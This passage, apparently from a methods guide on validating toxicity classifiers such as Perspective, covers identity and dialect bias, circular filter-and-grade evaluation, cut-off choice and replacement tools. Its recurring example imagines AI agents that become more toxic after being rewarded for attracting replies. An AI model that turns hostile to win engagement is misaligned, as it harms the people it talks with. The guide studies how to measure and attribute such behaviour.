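| Position | People | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
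| 1 | Fox News | Fox News |
| 2 | MSNBC | PBS |
| 3 | PBS | MSNBC |

All the differences between programmes were statistically significant, including the one that Perspective's scores reversed. The excerpts over-represented uncivil passages, but counts from the full transcripts showed the same reversal. MSNBC's incivility was often sarcastic. People rated one passage 7.5 out of 10 for incivility, but Perspective scored it 0.12.

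Yet only one of the excerpts that people had rated as civil or borderline scored above 0.5. A high score was therefore good evidence that an excerpt was uncivil, but the average score was a bad guide to which programme was less civil. The classifier could be useful to a moderator looking for uncivil excerpts and still be unsuitable for a political scientist comparing programmes.

Mentions of identity caused another kind of error. In an early evaluation, Jigsaw found that its model scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. It published the finding, held a public competition to reduce such errors and changed the model. Hede and colleagues later found that words such as "Black", "gay", "Muslim" and "feminist" still raised scores. Errors also varied by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

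### What happened when researchers detoxified a model

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, tried to make a language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic. They used three methods, separately and together:

- a. They removed documents from the training data if Perspective scored them above a limit. The strictest limit, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- b. They filtered outputs with a separate classifier based on BERT, an older language model. The system wrote up to four continuations and returned the first with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified.
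- c. They used a method called PPLM to steer the model's internal state towards text that a small classifier rated as non-toxic.

The researchers tested the results on RealToxicityPrompts. At least three people then rated each of about 300 continuations per model. The researchers oversampled high-scoring continuations and reweighted the averages to correct for this. The last column shows the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings.

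| Model | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, other prompts | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 44% | 0.49 |
| Strictly filtered training data | 41% | 17% | 0.30 |
| Filtered outputs | 31% | 5% | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 8% | 1% | 0.49 |

Welbl and colleagues found that people agreed the detoxified models were less toxic, and that the models' average human ratings fell largely in line with their average Perspective scores. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores suggested. After the strongest interventions, most of these high-scoring continuations were false positives.

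Some of this would happen with any classifier, because precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer. The correlations also don't fall steadily, and the last comes from a sample with only three continuations in the top score range.

But the false alarms also had a pattern. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained on strictly filtered data. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

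Perspective also exaggerated a difference between dialects. When prompted with tweets, the model trained on strictly filtered data had a 22% probability of toxicity for African-American English and 14% for White-aligned English. People's average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, so they found no clear difference. With only 100 continuations per group, they could have missed a small one.

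The forum team should worry most about errors on posts that mention identity. If the agents learned that arguments about religion or sexuality attract replies, their posts would mention identity more often, and a classifier with Perspective's bias would flag more of them even if the agents remained polite. So the team should check separately how many of the flagged posts that mention an identity are really toxic.

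### When the same tool filters and grades

DeepMind's first method used Perspective both to choose the training data and to score the model. To see why this is circular, suppose a training set contains 1,000 toxic documents, and the classifier flags the 600 that are openly abusive but misses the 400 that are sarcastic. Suppose it also flags 300 harmless documents about gay life.

A developer who deletes everything the classifier flags removes the 300 harmless documents from the training data but leaves the sarcastic insults. If the same classifier then scores the model's output, it will find little open abuse and miss the sarcastic insults. The score will look excellent, but it won't measure what the model lost by not training on the harmless documents.

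Welbl and colleagues found such losses by measuring how well their models predicted text. The strictest filter made the model predict text about as poorly as one a third of its size. Predictions worsened most on text about marginalised groups and on tweets in African-American English.

The output filter was a BERT classifier, chosen so that Perspective would not both filter and grade the outputs. That was an improvement, but the classifier was trained on Civil Comments, a large set of comments that Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective, had released with toxicity labels. The two classifiers could therefore still make some of the same errors, as related translation metrics can.

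Shared data can also make validation results look better than they are. When Arhin and colleagues relabelled texts from three datasets, they used Perspective and the open classifier Detoxify as outside checks. The original Jigsaw labels agreed well with Perspective and one version of Detoxify, which did not surprise them because the developers of both classifiers had used the Jigsaw dataset.

Hartmann and colleagues describe a longer loop, in which researchers trained classifiers and text-steering methods on Perspective's labels, then used Perspective to evaluate the results. Human labels break such loops, as long as people also read some posts the classifier did not flag.

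### Studies that checked the classifier first

Perspective did better in several studies where researchers tested it on the kind of text they were studying. Saveski and colleagues randomly sampled 3,000 tweets and had three crowd workers label each one. They chose a cut-off of 0.531 using 600 tweets, then tested it on the other 2,400. Accuracy was 82% and F1 was 0.63, rising to 91% and 0.73 on tweets where all three workers agreed. The workers often disagreed (alpha was only 0.32), so even an excellent classifier could not have matched their majority labels perfectly. The study's main findings also held with cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.7.

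In *Why So Toxic?*, a study of chatbots by Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), three of the authors labelled 950 queries and responses. They report 92.9% agreement with Perspective and a correlation of 0.54. They took their cut-off of 0.5 from earlier work, so they could not have fitted it to these labels. But most of the sentences were probably harmless, which would make high agreement likely even by chance, so the correlation is more informative.

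*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) asked models to describe pictures that differed mainly in the race, gender or build of the person shown. Three authors labelled 50 responses, spread evenly across Perspective's scale. With a cut-off of 0.3, adding Perspective as a fourth rater left Fleiss' kappa at 0.88. However, the researchers had found this cut-off using the same 50 responses.

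They also labelled a second set of 50, all of which described the person as Black. Kappa was 0.86 among the three people and fell to 0.72 when Perspective was added as a fourth rater. Half the pairs were still pairs of people, so agreement between Perspective and one person must have been roughly 0.58. Perspective had flagged harmless descriptions, such as one of a Black police officer with a gun in her holster.

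This bias matters because the study measures whether models write more toxic text about some groups than others. Images of Black people accounted for 40% to 50% of the highest scores in one comparison, and Perspective's bias could explain part of that share. The study's main measure uses the scores directly, so a better cut-off would not have removed the bias.

| Study | Cut-off | How the researchers chose it | Tested on fresh data? |
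|---|---|---|---|
| Saveski and colleagues | 0.531 | Tuned on 600 tweets | Yes, on 2,400 |
| Si and colleagues | 0.5 | Taken from earlier work | Not tuned, so all 950 labels were fresh |
| Howard and colleagues | 0.3 | Found on 50 responses | No, though a second set of 50 gave lower agreement |

A cut-off applies only to the classifier and kind of text it was chosen for. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used Detoxify with a cut-off of 0.82, chosen by manual annotation, to find uncivil posts by US legislators. This flagged 0.8% of their tweets. We can't assume that 0.82 means the same thing on Perspective's scale, or even for Detoxify on another site.

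The best cut-off also varies between people. For each participant, Kumar and colleagues found the cut-off that best separated the comments that person wanted to see from those they didn't. The median was 0.61, but for 21.6% of participants, flagging everything worked best. Personal cut-offs raised average accuracy from 37% to 68%. However, each person had rated only 20 comments, and the researchers do not describe testing the cut-offs on other comments, so the gain is probably overstated.

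The failures remain, but these studies show that a team can find out in advance whether Perspective suits its purpose. Hartmann and colleagues also caution against concluding that Perspective was worse than its closed rivals. Jigsaw published training data, documentation and evidence of bias, while other companies released much less for critics to examine.

### What is replacing Perspective

| Replacement | Main advantage | Main concern |
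|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | A saved copy does not change | Trained on Jigsaw's data; covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free and easy to use | OpenAI can change the model behind the name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open weights, and users can supply their own definition | Each new definition needs its own validation |
| General LLM judges | Can follow detailed instructions and read a whole thread | Agreement with people varies widely between tasks |
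| Evaluators built into safety benchmarks | Everyone who uses the benchmark gets the same grader | May target harms other than toxicity |

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the documentation of several of these tools but did not test them. They found that none had both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify's own documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone, which is one of the errors Kumar and colleagues found in Perspective.

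Hanley and Durumeric trained and released a classifier that outperformed Perspective on the Civil Comments test set, then used it on 89.6 million tweets. The test labels came from Jigsaw, so the result shows that the new classifier better reproduces Jigsaw's idea of toxicity in news comments. It doesn't show how well either tool would match people's judgements of the tweets.

Researchers can avoid that dependence by writing their own definition for an LLM judge. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025; version with labels from May 2026) used GPT-4.1 to score politicians' tweets from 0 (civil) to 3 (most uncivil). The model received no information about party or country. The paper gives the full prompt and exact model version, so others can repeat the scoring as long as OpenAI offers that version. Repeating it in ten years would require a model that researchers can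 store.

An LLM judge needs checking too, since GPT-4o's toxicity ratings agreed only moderately with people's on JUDGE-BENCH. AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the nonprofit MLCommons, has numbered versions, which solves the problem of unannounced changes, but a version number doesn't show whether the grader would agree with people on forum posts.

A team that relied on Perspective should score its saved posts with it one last time before the end of December, then score the same posts with the new tool. The team could choose a cut-off at which the new tool flags the same share of posts, but the two tools might still flag different ones. People should label a sample of the posts where the tools disagree and some where they agree.

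### "This post is toxic"

A flag alone is weak evidence about one post, since only about a quarter of the posts flagged before training may have been toxic.

To use a score to support a claim about toxicity, the team needs to know how often people judge similar posts with similar scores to be toxic. Suppose people label 300 of the forum's posts that score above 0.9 and find 270 toxic. Another of the forum's posts in that range then has about a 90% chance of being toxic, which is good enough for deciding what a moderator reads first.

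If the team wants to accuse a particular agent of toxicity, three people can read the post in its thread in about 90 seconds. They can tell whether "nice work, genius" is praise or an insult, which a classifier cannot do if it scores each post in isolation. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters, so an insult at the end of a long post would not have affected the score. A low score is poor evidence that a long or sarcastic post is harmless.

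### "These agents are more toxic than those"

When the score is used to compare two groups, the classifier's errors must not favour one of them, as the errors in the news programme comparison did. The team needs labelled posts from both groups, scores from one version of the classifier, and a difference that holds at more than one cut-off.

The two groups should also respond to the same material. Si and colleagues' smallest chatbot gave toxic responses to about 8% of comments from 4chan's politics board, but to 1% or 2% of comments from each of four Reddit communities. Testing one chatbot on 4chan comments and another on Reddit comments would mostly measure the difference between the sites.

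For the forum, the team could have the agents from before and after training reply to the same 1,000 threads, then have people label the replies without knowing which version wrote them. If the labelers call 13 of the replies from before training toxic and 91 of those from after, the difference is 7.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5.9 to 9.7. The whole interval is above three points, the smallest difference the team decided in advance to count as a finding. The team could then say that the later agents are more toxic on threads like these, even if the classifier's estimate of the difference were wrong.

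### "This training made the agents toxic"

The agents could have become more toxic for reasons unrelated to the reward for replies, because further training of any kind might have weakened the politeness that the model's developer taught it. The team therefore needs control agents that start from the same model and get the same amount of training, but with the reply counts shuffled between posts. If 9.1% of posts are toxic with the real reward and 6.0% with the shuffled one, the reward for replies accounts for only about three percentage points.

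The team also needs to repeat the training. Fifty agents that learn together on one forum influence one another, so they are closer to one observation than to fifty. Suppose the team trains five forums with the real reward and five with the shuffled one, and every forum in the first group turns out more toxic than every forum in the second. If the reward made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 252. Labelling 500 posts from each forum, with three raters per post, would take 125 hours.

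Toxicity can also spread through replies. Saveski and colleagues found that toxic tweets were more likely than other tweets to receive toxic replies, so a few hostile agents could raise the rate for the whole forum. Testing each agent alone on the same threads would show whether the training changed most of the agents or only a few that provoked the rest.

Even then, "more toxic" is easier to support than "toxic". If raters judge 9% of the agents' posts to be toxic, but also 12% of posts on a comparable forum for people, calling the agents toxic would be misleading. "Toxic" also suggests a lasting tendency, so the team would have to find similar behaviour on other topics and in conversations with people. Without that evidence, the team should say that rewarding the agents for replies made them more toxic on this forum.
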